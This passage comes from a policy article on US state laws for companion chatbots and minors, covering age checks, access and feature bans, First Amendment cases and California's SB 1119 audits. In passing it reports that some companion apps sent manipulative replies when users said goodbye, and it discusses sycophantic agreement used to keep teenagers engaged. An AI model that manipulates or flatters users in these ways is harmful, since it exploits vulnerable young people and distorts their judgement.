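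The signal may also be missing when someone uses a chatbot in a web browser. For those users, California's proposed regulations would allow facial age estimation, government identification, or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. They would not accept self-declaration. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy Colorado's 2026 chatbot law, so a company might need only one system for both states.

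An access ban looks easiest to enforce, because an investigator can pose as a 15-year-old and check whether the chatbot grants access. However, someone must first decide which chatbots the ban covers. JCOTS argues that distinguishing AI companions from general chatbots used for companionship isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying language models and their design features. A teenager could still discuss the same problems with ChatGPT if the ban covered only companions, but extending it to ChatGPT would also take away help with homework.

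A feature ban avoids much of this problem because it can apply to every chatbot. The difficulty is testing what each chatbot does over long conversations. A ban covering users of all ages would at least make testing simpler, since investigators wouldn't need to pose as teenagers or wonder which version of the chatbot they had received.

### What American courts may allow

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, and courts haven't settled whether it protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled, so no appeal tested either point.

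If chatbot output counts as speech, the closest precedent for a ban on minors is probably *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that minors have free speech rights too. It also dismissed the psychological research behind the law, largely because the studies showed correlations and didn't prove that games caused aggression.

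That part of the ruling could make a law on humanlike features hard to defend. No trial has shown that any of the features on New York's list harms adolescents, and much of the remaining evidence is correlational. A state could argue that a companion chatbot's responses are tailored to the individual child, whereas a game has the same story for everyone. It could also argue that a product that sends pleading messages to a lonely 13-year-old is closer to a manipulative sales technique than to a film. Courts might accept these arguments, but doing so would extend existing law.

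*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) offers more support for age gates. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied a fairly lenient test, reasoning that minors have no right to such material and that the burden on adults was incidental.

That reasoning fits an age gate on sexual role-play well, but it fits one on friendly conversation much less well because minors generally have a right to read kind words and opinions. A state that may demand identification for pornography could not assume that it may also do so for companion chatbots.

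The three designs have different legal weaknesses. An access ban blocks the most speech for minors, including much that is harmless. A feature ban blocks less, but it singles out speech by its content, and New York's clause on personal opinions seems especially vulnerable to legal challenge. A universal ban avoids age checks but restricts adults, and since *Butler v. Michigan* (1957) the Supreme Court has refused to let states limit adults to what is suitable for children. A universal rule would be more likely to survive in court if it covered only deception, such as a chatbot claiming to be human.

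### California's risk assessments and audits

From July 2027, California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy, and discrimination. Companies must document how they tested for these harms and take measures that reasonably reduce any risks they find.

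The first independent audit is due by January 2029, or before release if the chatbot comes out after that, and further audits follow every two years. An auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The company must publish a short summary, but any full report that goes to the attorney general stays confidential.

The law also lets companies choose among the three designs. A company that excludes minors escapes most of the duties and mainly has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so. One that admits minors has to give them a restricted version. One that doesn't check ages has to give everyone that version, with memory and push notifications turned off and use limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Adults would probably dislike those limits, so few companies are likely to choose the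 third option. Excluding minors may well be the cheapest option. That incentive is odd because the state's governor vetoed an earlier bill for fear of a total ban.

California's restricted version overlaps heavily with New York's, but it requires companies only to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the forbidden behaviour. That behaviour includes claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. California's version seems better drafted in two places. Its limit on memory exempts information needed for a child's safety, so a chatbot could still warn a child about a peanut allergy. Its limit on praise and flattery applies only when they are "disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot could presumably still tell a student that a sensible plan is thoughtful.

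But the wording on flattery may miss the larger problem, which is agreement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the version that legislators considered in June covered "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined sycophancy as validating what the user wants in order to keep them engaged. The final text mentions only praise and flattery. A chatbot that calmly agrees with a teenager's side of every quarrel may therefore comply with it, even though agreement affected adults' judgement far more than tone did.

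The June version would also have required annual audits and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. Industry groups objected that the bill was too prescriptive and burdensome, and one said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final law requires audits every two years, gives researchers no access to the data, and includes an exemption until 2032 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption probably covers many dedicated companion apps, including some of those that sent manipulative replies when users said goodbye.

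SB 1119 also leaves a gap in timing. It deletes the older law's specific protections for minors, such as the reminders every three hours. As written, the deletion takes effect in January 2027, but the replacements don't start until July.

Risk assessments raise a separate constitutional problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of an earlier California law that made online companies assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. The court thought this requirement probably forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject and to act as censors for the state. The assessments in SB 1119 mostly cover harms from using a product, which may be easier to defend, but psychological harm from a chatbot usually comes from what it writes.

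An audit under this law checks whether a company had suitable policies, followed them, and tested whether its measures worked. It doesn't establish whether teenagers are less lonely or less dependent as a result. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments by companies have mostly failed and that a lack of public data delayed useful laws. It recommends that legislators require transparency and review the effects of their laws. California's audits could contribute to such a review if companies published their test results in enough detail, but a short summary every two years won't help much in measuring *f*.

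Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that other states could adopt either New York's or California's approach when their legislatures return in 2027. If some states choose each approach, researchers could compare similar teenagers on either side of a state border, before and after each law takes effect. Researchers would need to begin the surveys before the laws take effect, as Australia did, and ask about every chatbot a teenager uses, including those that don't comply with the law.
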